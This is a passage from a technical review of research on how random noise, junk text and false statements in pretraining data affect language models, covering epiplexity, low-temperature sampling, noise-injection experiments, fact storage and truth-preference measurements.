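where P is the probability that the program gives to the data. Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that run within a time limit T and choose the one with the lowest total cost. The length of that program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that stays unpredictable for such a learner.

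A pattern belongs in the best program only if describing it takes fewer bits than it saves. In a string of n random bits, no pattern saves anything, so the best program is a few lines that assign every string the same probability. The epiplexity is therefore tiny and the entropy is about n bits. A string of alternating zeros and ones has very little of either. Ordinary prose has a good deal of both, because grammar, subject matter and style help predict the text but leave much of it undetermined.

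The time limit accounts for text such as hash codes, which look random but come from a short procedure. Only a learner with unlimited time could search for that procedure. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for any learner that runs in a reasonable time, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. Their everyday example of text with almost nothing to learn is a configuration file full of random keys and hashes.

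In practice they estimate epiplexity from the loss during training. If P₀, P₁ and so on are the successive states of the network, Z_i is the example it meets at step i, and P_M is the finished network, then

epiplexity ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)].

On a graph of the loss, the amount a network has learned from a text is the area between the curve and its final level. In an invented example, a network's loss on prose over six successive blocks of a million tokens is 8, 6, 5, 4.5, 4.2 and 4 bits per token. The excess over the final level adds up to 7.7 million bits. On random hexadecimal digits, the loss would fall to 4 bits almost at once, because the sixteen digits are equally likely, and stay there. Both curves end at 4 bits, but the area for the digits is close to zero. A high loss on part of the training text therefore doesn't show that the network has stored much of that text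 in its weights.

Finzi and colleagues call this estimate a heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which does not give a bound on the result, and it does not guarantee a program that runs within the time limit. Their more rigorous method trains a second network on text generated by the first and adds up the differences between the two networks' predictions, which takes two to ten times as long. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in the same order.

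One experiment shows the separation. Researchers trained transformers to predict the result of 48 steps of a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that a fixed rule updates. Rule 15 produces a simple pattern, and the loss fell quickly to its final level. Rule 30 produces a result that looks random, so the loss did not fall and the estimated epiplexity was negligible. Rule 54 produces a mixture of order and disorder, and the loss kept falling slowly. The network acquired far more structure from rule 54 than from the other two, although all three rules are equally short.

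For natural data, the team compared OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training text, with chess games and small images, using networks of up to 160 million weights. OpenWebText had the most epiplexity. The images had the least, and over 99% of their information was random. Even for the text, epiplexity was only a tiny fraction of the total information. By this measure, most of the information in a web page is detail that a model of that size never turns into reusable structure.

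The fraction should shrink further as datasets grow. Finzi and colleagues used published formulas for how loss falls with data to derive that, with unlimited computing power, the epiplexity of D tokens grows as D to the power 1 − β. With a common estimate of 0.28 for β, ten times as much text contains about five times as much learnable structure, while the random part grows roughly tenfold. This comes close to giving a precise meaning to Karpathy's phrase about noise washing away.

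However, it does so only for random noise. The comparison did not separate good web pages from bad ones, and OpenWebText is already a selected set of pages. Epiplexity also counts every kind of structure, including that of a spam template or a conspiracy theory with its own vocabulary and reasoning. The best program would store both if they occurred often enough. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not mean that what the model has learned will be useful for a particular task.

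Repetition can make noise worth storing. Storing a 256-bit hash that appears on one page saves nothing. If the same hash appears on a thousand pages, storing it once takes 256 bits and saves nearly 256,000. Removing duplicates before training therefore saves time and also reduces the benefit of memorising noise. Real networks are also not the shortest possible programs. A network with spare capacity can memorise random strings, as Karpathy noted, even when doing so doesn't shorten the two-part code. The theory describes how much structure there is to learn, but a network may also store useless detail.

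### Why the output can be cleaner than the data

Even a perfect predictor of web text repeats mistakes as often as they appear on the web. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked when a model trained only to imitate people can outperform each of them. They first showed that it cannot if several experts are equally likely to answer each question. The best imitator then reproduces the average of their answers, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's.

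Lowering the temperature changes the result. Zhang and colleagues consider a single expert who gives a correct answer with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks at random from all possible answers:

f(y | x) = ρ/|Y| + (1 − ρ) × f*(y | x).

Here x is the question, y an answer, |Y| the number of possible answers, and f* an expert who is always right. The random errors add the same small amount to every answer's probability, so a correct answer always stays the most likely. Below some temperature, a model trained on the error-prone expert's answers will therefore outperform that expert. Low temperature acts as a majority vote among the people in the training text, so with several experts, the general condition for outperforming the best of them is that always choosing the most common answer would do so.

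How much the vote helps depends on how the errors are spread. At temperature 0.5, a program squares each probability and rescales the results. If the right token has probability 0.6 and a hundred wrong ones share the remaining 0.4 equally, each has 0.004. The right token's square is 0.36 and the wrong tokens' squares add up to 0.0016, so after rescaling, the model picks the right token 99.6% of the time. The table compares this with other cases.

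| Answers in the training text | Right at temperature 1 (%) | Right at temperature 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% right, errors spread over 100 answers | 60 | 99.6 |
| 20% right, errors spread over 100 answers | 20 | 86.2 |
| 60% right, everyone else gives the same wrong answer | 60 | 69.2 |
| 40% right, everyone else gives the same wrong answer | 40 | 30.8 |

In the second row, four people in five are wrong, but the model is still usually right because no single mistake is common. In the last row, most people make the same mistake, so lowering the temperature makes the model worse, and at a temperature near zero it would make that mistake every time.

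The vote is also over tokens, which can differ from a vote over answers. Suppose 60% of pages have the facts right but begin the explanation in ten equally common ways, while the other 40% repeat one false slogan. Each correct opening then has a probability of 0.06, and the slogan has 0.4. At temperature 0.5, the model starts on a correct explanation only 18% of the time. Popular myths tend to have a fixed wording, so this effect may favor them over correct explanations.

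Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess. They trained transformers with 50 million weights to predict the records of games from the website Lichess, one character at a time, without giving the models the board or the rules. Each model trained only on games by players up to a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass the players in its training data.

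Lowering the temperature of the weakest of these models from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The model's estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, presumably ones where random sampling would sometimes have produced a blunder.

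The failure at 1500 fits the theory if stronger players make fewer scattered errors and more shared ones. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player with noise added, but the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Zhang and colleagues found that moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with stronger players, though with only three datasets this evidence is suggestive at best.

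Conversation is less like chess than the result might suggest. A chess position usually has a few best moves, but a remark has many acceptable replies, and the most common one is often just the blandest. The team found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but those passages contain the answers, so the test shows little about errors a model has learned from the web. They also note that removing errors is not the same as finding solutions that no human expert could have found.

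### When people share the same mistakes

People who are wrong about something are often wrong in the same way, so majority voting may not correct their errors. For this reason, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, go beyond majority voting, which they call skill denoising, and describe two other ways for a model to do better than its sources. In skill selection, the model relies on the people who know the subject. In skill generalization, it combines facts from different people into an answer that none of them had.

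They tested each with invented facts about fictional entities, so that the models could not already know the answers. They trained GPT-2 on short paragraphs written by simulated experts. In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and was wrong about the rest, with the errors drawn separately for each expert. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of them correctly when it always chose the most likely token. This is close to the second row of the table above. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed near that of the individual experts.

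Skill selection applies the mixture formula to expertise, and it works if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. Each averages 60% over both fields. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the doctor writes 80% of the text about medicine, a model that imitates the mixture is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time in both fields. It beats each of them overall, even at temperature 1. The negative result from *Transcendence* does not apply because it assumed that every expert was equally likely to answer every question. If the lawyer and the doctor wrote equally often about both fields, the model would be right only 60% of the time.

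Abreu and colleagues state the condition for two experts a and b as

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0.

Here r is an expert's expected score on question x, and g is the probability that text about x comes from that expert. For the condition to hold, experts who do better on a question must also tend to write more of the text about it. Web text probably meets this condition for contract law or compiler errors, which few outsiders discuss. This is much less clear for diet, vaccines or economic policy, which many people write about confidently.

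In the experiment, the experts wrote more often about facts in areas they knew. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 10% or 1% of the facts. The more strictly the experts kept to their own areas, the more accurate the model was. But the experts' errors were apparently still independent of one another, so the result does not show that this selection can overcome a misconception that most outsiders share.

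Skill generalization was harder. The team asked a model with a billion weights to chain two facts when no single expert knew both. It answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for the shortcut of guessing based on which entities often appear with the relation being asked about. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%.

Source inference and low temperature can also reinforce each other, since context changes which answer is most probable and low temperature makes that answer more probable still. Suppose 30% of the pages on some topic are careful, and a certain myth appears on 20% of the careful pages and 80% of the careless ones. The myth then appears on 62% of all pages. If the context doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of page, a model at temperature 0.5 would repeat the myth 73% of the time. If a well-written opening raises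 the probability of a careful source to 95%, the myth's probability falls to 23% at temperature 1 and 8% at temperature 0.5. But if 60% of the careful pages also repeated the myth, its probability after the same opening would be 61% at temperature 1 and 71% at temperature 0.5.

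## Experiments that add random or useless text to the training data

If random text contains nothing to learn, adding it to a training set should do little harm. Researchers can test this by mixing a known amount of random text into fairly clean text, training a network on the mixture, and measuring its loss on clean text it has not seen.

### Noise kept apart from the text

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained networks with the design and size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) on OpenWebText, which holds about 8 billion tokens. To imitate the gibberish that a crawler collects when it decodes a page wrongly, they drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary of about 50,000. They made about 100 of these tokens more frequent, because some tokens are also more common in real gibberish. They appended the noise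 to the training set so that it made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total. The training data was split into stretches of 1,024 tokens, so almost every stretch was either all prose or all noise.

The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. For a network with a loss of 2.9, a 1% rise lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 5.5% to 5.3%. Ru and colleagues also trained a network with 774 million weights on data with 5% noise. After 100,000 steps (updates of the weights), its loss was 2.83, compared with 2.82 without noise. These rounded figures are too close to show whether the larger network tolerates noise better.

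Even this small harm is partly due to noise taking the place of text. The gap shrank when Ru and colleagues compared networks that had taken the same number of steps on clean text. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide figures for a clearer comparison in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*. They trained networks with 160 million weights on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and replaced a share of the training sequences with random tokens.

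| Sequences replaced by noise | Loss after 10,000 steps | Loss after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.627 | 3.506 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.529 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.582 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.656 |

At 10,000 steps, 50% noise raises the loss by 5.3%. But a network trained for 20,000 steps on half noise processes as much real text as one trained for 10,000 steps on text alone, and its loss is only 0.8% higher (3.656 versus 3.627). The comparison is rough, because the size of the updates probably followed a different schedule in the longer runs. Still, it suggests that noise did most of its harm by using up computation that could have gone to real text.

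Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, added noise to 670 million tokens of web text without removing any of the text. They made the noise by inventing 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and stringing them together at random into documents. A network with 15 million weights did worse with the noise, even after long training. The noise did less harm in larger networks, and noise equal to 20% of the text even improved their results. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the noise may have discouraged overfitting, or that it resembled real text in having short words separated by spaces. A network can learn the spellings of the invented words, but all 10,000 amount to only about 260,000 bits, which is negligible for a network with hundreds of millions of weights.

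### Why the cost can be smaller than the share of noise

Ru and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let α be the share of noise in the training data. They assume that noise and clean text never share a context, so that no sequence of tokens can occur in both. The loss then splits into two separate parts:

loss on the mixture = α × loss on noise + (1 − α) × loss on clean text.

Under this assumption, the best prediction after a clean context is the same as if the noise did not exist, which is the extreme case of the mixture formula in the previous section. A network with unlimited capacity would therefore predict clean text just as well with the noise as without it. A real network has limited capacity, so it might have to predict text a little worse to predict noise a little better. The proposition is about when this trade improves its predictions overall.

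Take a network trained on clean text alone. Let p_c be the typical probability that it gives to the actual next token of clean text, and p_n the same for noise. (Each is e raised to the power of minus the loss.) Suppose that training on the mixture lowers p_c by ε and raises p_n by ε/k. The number k is then a price, the probability that the network gives up on text for each unit it gains on noise. The exchange lowers the total loss only if

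α × p_c > (1 − α) × k × p_n.

If the left side is larger than the right, the total loss is lowest when the amount given up, ε, equals the difference between the two sides. Otherwise, no exchange of this kind lowers the total loss, so the noise doesn't change which network is best.

If the loss on clean text is 2.9, p_c is about 0.055. If the network spreads its predictions evenly over the vocabulary when it meets noise, p_n is about 0.00002. With these values, giving up accuracy on clean text to predict noise better stops lowering the overall loss once k exceeds about 146 at 5% noise, or about 690 at 20% noise. For random tokens k should be large, because a network that already spreads its predictions evenly can hardly improve on them, however much accuracy it gives up on clean text. Ru and colleagues prove that k grows with the loss on the noise, and their measurements during training put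 it well above one. However, the proposition does not fix the size of k, so it explains why noise does little harm only to the extent that those measurements support a large k.

The assumption about contexts is only approximately true, because random tokens could spell out any sentence and the first token of a stretch could come from either prose or noise. But with the figures above, a typical prose token is nearly 2,800 times as likely in prose as in noise, so one or two tokens are usually enough to tell them apart.

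The proposition also implies that noise should do less harm when it is easier to predict, because there is less to gain from sacrificing accuracy on text to fit it. To test this, Ru and colleagues drew noise tokens from a bell curve centred on the middle of the numbered vocabulary, with a standard deviation of 500 positions. The lowest possible loss on this Gaussian noise is about 7.6, compared with about 10.8 for uniform noise, which is drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary. As predicted, the network trained with 5% Gaussian noise had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained with 5% uniform noise. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, though, networks trained with noise did better than the one trained without it, which the proposition does not predict.

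They apply the same reasoning to multilingual training, where French is in a sense noise to a network learning English. If both languages are about equally predictable and equally common, the network doesn't learn one much better by learning the other worse. The reasoning would extend to spam templates and forum threads on the web, if the network has enough capacity for both.

### Does random noise harm later uses?

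Ru and colleagues also warn that noise may damage a network's performance on later tasks even when its loss hardly changes. They froze each trained network and trained a simple classifier on its internal states to identify the opinion in a review or the topic of a newsgroup post. The table gives average accuracy over four tests, first with a linear classifier and then with a small neural network.

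| Noise in the training data | Linear classifier (%) | Small neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16 | 71.02 |
| 1% uniform | 71.28 | 71.55 |
| 5% uniform | 71.13 | 70.93 |
| 20% uniform | 71.26 | 71.26 |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.78 | 71.08 |

The figures support the warning only for Gaussian noise and the linear classifier, where accuracy falls by 1.4 points. More than half of that fall comes from one of the four tests, which grades film reviews on a five-step scale. The fall disappears when the small neural network replaces the linear classifier, so the frozen network still holds the information, but in a form that is harder for a linear classifier to use. Uniform noise, which Ru and colleagues designed to resemble real gibberish, makes almost no difference even at 20%. Each row also comes from a single pretrained network. As a remedy, Ru and colleagues propose an extra term in the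 training of the linear classifier. It adds 0.9 points for the Gaussian network but also 0.7 points for the clean one, so most of its benefit is unrelated to noise.

### Noise inside documents

Real noise often appears in the middle of useful text, such as hash codes in software change logs. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the chess experiments) studied this case in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They either inserted random tokens between the real tokens of each document or overwrote real tokens with random ones. They also varied the number of distinct tokens in the noise, because a hash code uses only digits and a few letters.

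The researchers trained networks with between 480 million and 5.2 billion weights on part of the text mixture for Meta's Llama 4. They repeated each setting with 20 random seeds, which change the network's starting weights, and counted a run as collapsed if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps in a row. Without added noise, no run collapsed at any network size.

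Some training runs collapsed when noise was added. At 55% noise, collapse became more common as the number of distinct noise tokens fell from the whole vocabulary of 200,000 to five. It hardly mattered which five tokens Zhang and colleagues chose, even though some sets were extremely common in the clean text and others never appeared in it. Inserting noise between clean tokens did more damage than overwriting clean tokens with it. Deeper networks collapsed much more often, and wider ones only slightly more often. The most sensitive network, which had 35 layers and 2.5 billion weights, collapsed in three of 20 runs (15%) at 5% noise. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

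How often training collapses depends on the settings. Zhang and colleagues used a peak learning rate (the size of each update) of 0.0185, about 30 times the 0.0006 in the GPT-2 experiments, though the two figures are not directly comparable because Zhang's team rescaled the rate according to each network's width. They also left out QK-layernorm, a stabiliser that limits the scores that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Adding it to networks with 540 million weights prevented every collapse, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had failed without it.

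The same scores help to identify the cause of a collapse. After 1,000 steps, the maximum score was above about 1,800 in settings where noise caused collapses, and above about 4,000 where an excessive learning rate caused them. Noise therefore seems to cause a different kind of failure, rather than just causing the same one sooner.

The collapses are compatible with the small losses that Ru and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of noise, since Ru's team mostly drew tokens from the full vocabulary, which was the least dangerous choice in the tests by Zhang's team. The GPT-2 networks also had only 12 layers, and their noise came in separate stretches. Chance may also have played a part, because Ru's team trained just four small networks with noise. If each had a 15% risk of collapse, there would be about a 50% chance that none would collapse.

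Where the noise is placed also affects how well a perfect predictor can do. When noise tokens are scattered at random through every document, noise and text share contexts, and the assumption behind the proposition fails. At 5% noise, the best predictor must assign 5% probability to a noise token at every position. This multiplies the probability of each real token by 0.95 and adds 0.05 to its loss, nearly 2% of a loss of 2.9. The same amount of noise in separate stretches raised a real network's loss by only a tenth as much. Zhang and colleagues found that the loss on clean tokens rose with the amount of noise even in runs that stayed stable, though those runs also contained less real text.

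Training collapse has little effect on how a finished chatbot converses, because a developer who sees a collapse will change the settings or go back to an earlier saved version of the network. Ordinary web text also doesn't look like the most destructive mixtures. Henriksson and colleagues classed 4% of the lines in their FineWeb sample as leftover formatting and errors, and much of that is far more regular than random tokens.

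### Brief training that makes a network more tolerant

How much noise harms a network also depends on the network's state when it first trains on the noise. Guo and colleagues briefly trained networks on artificial sequences before any natural text. They generated these sequences with 1,000 small recurrent networks that had random, untrained weights. The sequences look like noise, but each token depends on earlier ones, so a transformer can learn from them.

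For a network with a billion weights, the course used 65 million tokens. At 15% noise, this network needed 49% less natural text to reach the same loss as one without the course. In the networks with 160 million weights, the course lowered the loss by 0.024 on clean text and by 0.057 at 50% noise. Since the course also helps on clean text, part of its benefit is not specific to noise.

Independent random tokens and nested brackets from a formal language gave much less benefit. Guo and colleagues also tested imitations that matched the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples in the artificial sequences but had no longer-range structure, and these barely helped. The benefit therefore came from dependence over longer distances.

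To see what had changed, the team measured how much of the attention at corrupted positions went to other corrupted positions. (A transformer's attention is the set of weights it uses to combine information from earlier tokens.) Networks given the course began with more of this attention than untrained ones. Within 2,000 steps of training on noisy text they had less, mainly in the later layers, while in networks without the course it kept rising. The course changed how the networks responded to noise during later training, rather than teaching them to ignore it in advance.

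Guo and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks waste effort modelling the noise. But the attention they measured between corrupted tokens could also be a way of keeping the noise separate, since a network must look at those tokens to recognise that it is in a corrupted stretch. The probe also differed from most of the training runs, which replaced whole sequences with noise rather than scattering noise tokens within clean ones.

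The benefit carried over to naturally poor text. The team used another language model to score FineWeb pages for predictability, then trained on either the most or the least predictable third. The least predictable third contained more bank-branch listings, advertising fragments and boilerplate, and the course helped more there. But a split by predictability misses junk that is easy to predict, such as a legal notice that thousands of sites share.

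None of these teams tested conversation. The closest measurement is LAMBADA, which tests whether a network can predict the last word of a passage when doing so requires the wider passage. When noise replaced half the training sequences, the average loss of Guo's smaller networks rose by 0.19, while their loss on these final words rose by about 0.68. At 10% noise, the loss on the final words did not rise. Replies in a conversation also depend on earlier text, so the average loss may understate how much heavy noise harms them. Much of the rise at 50% noise presumably came from losing the real text that the noise replaced, as it did for the average loss. LAMBADA's passages also differ from the web pages used for training.

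### Junk that looks like useful facts

Random tokens are easy to recognise, but much web junk looks like useful information. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested how such junk affects the storage of facts. They first measured how much a network can store, using biographies of invented people. Each biography gave details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, chosen at random so that no network could guess them. Apart from the name, one person's details contain about 47.6 bits of information. From the network's loss on only the names and details, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

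Networks with between 1 million and 500 million weights stored about two bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different wording, and about one bit per weight when each fact appeared 100 times. At two bits per weight, a network with 100 million weights could hold the details of nearly four million invented people. Patel's figure of 0.07 bits per training token for the largest Llama 3 he discussed is based on 16 bits per weight. At two bits per weight, the figure would be below 0.01.

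Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk to the useful biographies. Seven-eighths of the training tokens now came from biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so each of these people appeared about once or not at all. The table shows how many bits of useful facts the model stored per weight. The figures with junk are calculated from the proportional losses that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

| Appearances of each useful fact | Without junk | With seven-eighths junk |
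|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 300 | – | 0.33 |
| 600 | – | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 |

When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, adding junk text cut the storage of useful facts by a factor of 20. At 1,000 appearances, junk still cut storage by a factor of about 2.6, even though the run with junk took eight times as much training as a clean run with the same number of appearances.

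Allen-Zhu and Li describe this result as slower learning. They note that the networks learned almost nothing about the junk people, so the junk did not have this effect by filling the networks. The junk likely slowed learning because the two kinds of biography have the same form. After the words "was born on", only the name could indicate whether the person will appear again. Until the network has learned the names, seven updates in eight train it to predict details that will be of no further use.

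Two variations support this account. In one, the junk repeatedly described only 1,000 people, and it did no harm. A network can memorise so few people quickly, after which their biographies add little to the loss and so barely change the weights. In the other, Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography but didn't tell the network what the token meant. When each useful biography appeared 100 times, the token cut the reduction in storage from 20-fold to twofold. At 300 appearances, storage matched that of 100 appearances without junk. On real pages, a site's address might serve as such a marker.

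The result also shows a limit of the proposition about random noise. The useful and junk biographies have different names, so their full contexts seldom coincide and the formal assumption nearly holds, but the junk still did severe harm. A difference between useful and junk text protects a network only if the network can detect it easily. Random tokens and markers provide such a difference immediately, but millions of unfamiliar names do not.

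### Later tests of the competition for storage

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, replaced the junk biographies with real web text. They mixed similar invented biographies into FineWeb-Edu and trained networks with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. The number of memorised facts rose abruptly as the share of biographies increased. A network with 410 million weights, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text, but got 80% of the details right at 40%.

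More training did not remove the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained a network with 70 million weights on a mixture in which 20% of the text consisted of 320,000 biographies. Recall was still close to zero after each person had appeared about 3,000 times. By the estimate of two bits per weight, the network could store about 140 million bits, far more than the roughly 15 million in the biographical details, but that capacity was used for something else.

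They explain this as a packing problem. A network with limited capacity minimizes its total loss by using each bit of capacity where it reduces loss the most. Storing a fact reduces loss only when the fact appears, so the value of storing it depends on how often it appears. Storing another regularity of web text may reduce loss slightly on many tokens. If every biography is equally rare, they all stop being worth storing at the same point, which accounts for the sudden change. A larger network has already stored the most valuable regularities of the web, so the rarer facts become worth storing in its remaining capacity.

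The explanation implies that a network should learn more facts in total if some are removed from its training data. Gu and colleagues randomly removed some of the biographies so that each remaining one appeared more often, and the networks memorised more biographies in total. The competing text was FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face had selected for its educational value. Any text with a learnable pattern, not only junk, can therefore take storage space from a rare fact.

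Some damaged text is useful for the same reason. In another experiment, Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words within additional web pages and added the results to their 670 million tokens. Shuffled text is harder to tell from prose than invented words are, and it hurt their smallest network, but it still shows which words occur together. Networks with 330 million weights and enough training did better with shuffled text than without it, even when they were given several times as much shuffled text as real text. Real text was scarce in this experiment, and the networks went over it many times. A developer with plenty of unused real text would presumably gain more by training on that.

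Further training on well-formed junk text can also harm a finished model. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) tested this with posts from Twitter/X and reports that more junk caused more damage in all four models. The junk posts had as varied a vocabulary as the comparison posts, so repetition of words does not explain the effect.

This competition for capacity probably harms conversation less than it harms the recall of rare facts. That is an inference, because Allen-Zhu and Li measured only the recall of personal details, and the four teams that added random noise did not test dialogue either. People answer questions that someone has just asked in millions of threads, so by the reasoning of Gu and colleagues, a network reduces its loss a great deal by storing that habit. Storing a birthplace that appears on a handful of pages hardly reduces the loss, so a network short of capacity should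 leave out such facts first.

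## Experiments that mix true and false statements

A false statement can have the same form as a true one, so a model can't detect it the way it detects random tokens. Yet models trained on web pages that contradict one another usually answer simple factual questions correctly. This may be because next-token prediction favours true answers, or just because the true answer is the most common one in the training text. To distinguish between these explanations, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers from scratch on text in which right and wrong answers were equally common.

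The main training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions in English. Each problem appeared twice, once solved correctly and once with an error, and the format did not indicate which solution was right. In one version the errors were random. For example, a simplification might give 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other version the errors were coherent, because all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

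### Why the usual test flatters the model

The usual test for a preference checks whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. Suppose a training text gives 7 × 8 as 56 half the time and as one of ten equally common wrong answers the other half. A model that only copies these frequencies assigns 0.5 to 56 and 0.05 to each wrong answer. It therefore favours 56 by ten to one in every comparison, although it is as likely to give a wrong answer as the right one. If 54 were the only wrong answer, such a model would assign 0.5 to each and the test would show no preference.

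In general, when the errors take N forms, the correct answer gets 0.5 and each error gets 0.5/N. Copying the frequencies is enough to pass the test whenever N is at least two. Krestnikov instead listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced for a problem, about twelve on average, and measured

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false)),

where the sum runs over the whole list. In the example the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or exactly 50%, and it stays at 50% however many forms the errors take. A share above 50% means that the model gives the correct answer more probability than its frequency in the text would justify.

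### Random errors and a consistent false rule

The two measures give very different results for the same models. The "pairwise" column shows how often a model ranked the correct solution above the single wrong one in its training text.

| Weights in the model | Random errors, pairwise (%) | Random errors, share (%) | One false rule, share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
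| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

Only the largest model showed a preference for correct answers over random errors, and it was modest. The pairwise test makes this preference look about four times as large, since 87.4% is 37 points above chance and 59.0% is 9 points above.

The smaller models' low shares could hide a slight preference for the truth, because a small model spreads probability over answers it has never seen. On a related set of problems with no errors in the training text, the smallest model still gave about a third of the probability to the listed wrong answers, while the largest gave them 0.3%. On a second collection of problems, with a different error-making program, the share was already 57.6% at 12 million weights and reached 59.4% at 86 million. The evidence for a preference at 86 million weights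 is therefore stronger than the evidence against one in smaller models.

No model in the table assigned the correct solution a higher probability more than half the time when the false solutions followed one consistent rule. The shares fall slightly below 50% because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

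When false solutions follow a consistent rule, their frequency determines whether the model prefers them. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. Random errors had less influence, even in the majority. With four random errors for every correct solution, the largest model gave the correct answer a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% that copying the frequencies would give.

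The pairwise test is still useful to people who run models at low temperature, where models seldom choose scattered errors. When the 86-million-weight models always chose the most likely next token, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with the false rule. Part of that gap may arise because random errors, unlike a shared error, split their probability among many forms.

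### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov began with the idea that models tend to learn whatever gives the shortest description of the data, the principle behind the two-part code. Correct solutions all follow from a compact set of rules, whereas a model would have to memorise random errors one by one. A single false rule is about as compact as the true one, so the model would not favour the true rule. This account predicts that a false rule will get less probability if it takes longer to describe.

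Two experiments seemed to confirm the prediction under the old measure but not under the new one. In the first, wrong solutions followed several false rules, with one chosen at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the smallest model's pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but its share stayed at 48%. In the second, a single false rule added a number from a table to a product, and the table had between 1 and 64 entries. A longer table makes the rule longer to describe, yet the largest model's share fell from 55.6% with one entry to 51.3% with 64. Krestnikov withdrew both experiments as evidence and now treats compression as a motivation for the work rather than a demonstrated cause.

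The second experiment also produced an exception to the main result. A table with one entry is a single consistent false rule, but models of every size assigned more than half the probability to the correct answer, from 55.6% at 86 million weights to 63.0% at 12 million. The rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception, so what lets a false rule survive is still partly unknown.

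A third experiment kept the same list of possible errors but changed how the training text chose among them. The models were larger, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, and used a newer design. In one version, the choice was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error, using a ten-entry table that a model could learn. At 474 million weights, the share fell from 54.9% with random errors to 43.4% with learnable ones (chance was 50%). The drop was similar at the other sizes. When the choice depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, the models learned the rule less well and the share was about 49%.

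Predictability therefore affects how much probability errors receive, but a share below 50% for the correct answer does not mean that the models favored the false system. At 474 million weights, the correct answer still received 65% of the probability when compared directly with the error the rule selected. A rough combination of the two averages gives the correct answer 43% of the total, the selected error about 23%, and the other listed errors about 33%. Much of the probability lost by the correct answer thus went to errors the rule would not have chosen, and lower confidence in the arithmetic could explain some of the loss. The two versions of the training text also contained different problems.

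### Popular falsehoods in models trained on the web

For *TruthfulQA*, the best-known test of consistent falsehoods in full-size language models, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They called a false answer an imitative falsehood if it was likely under the model's training text. Learning that text better would make the model more likely to repeat the error.

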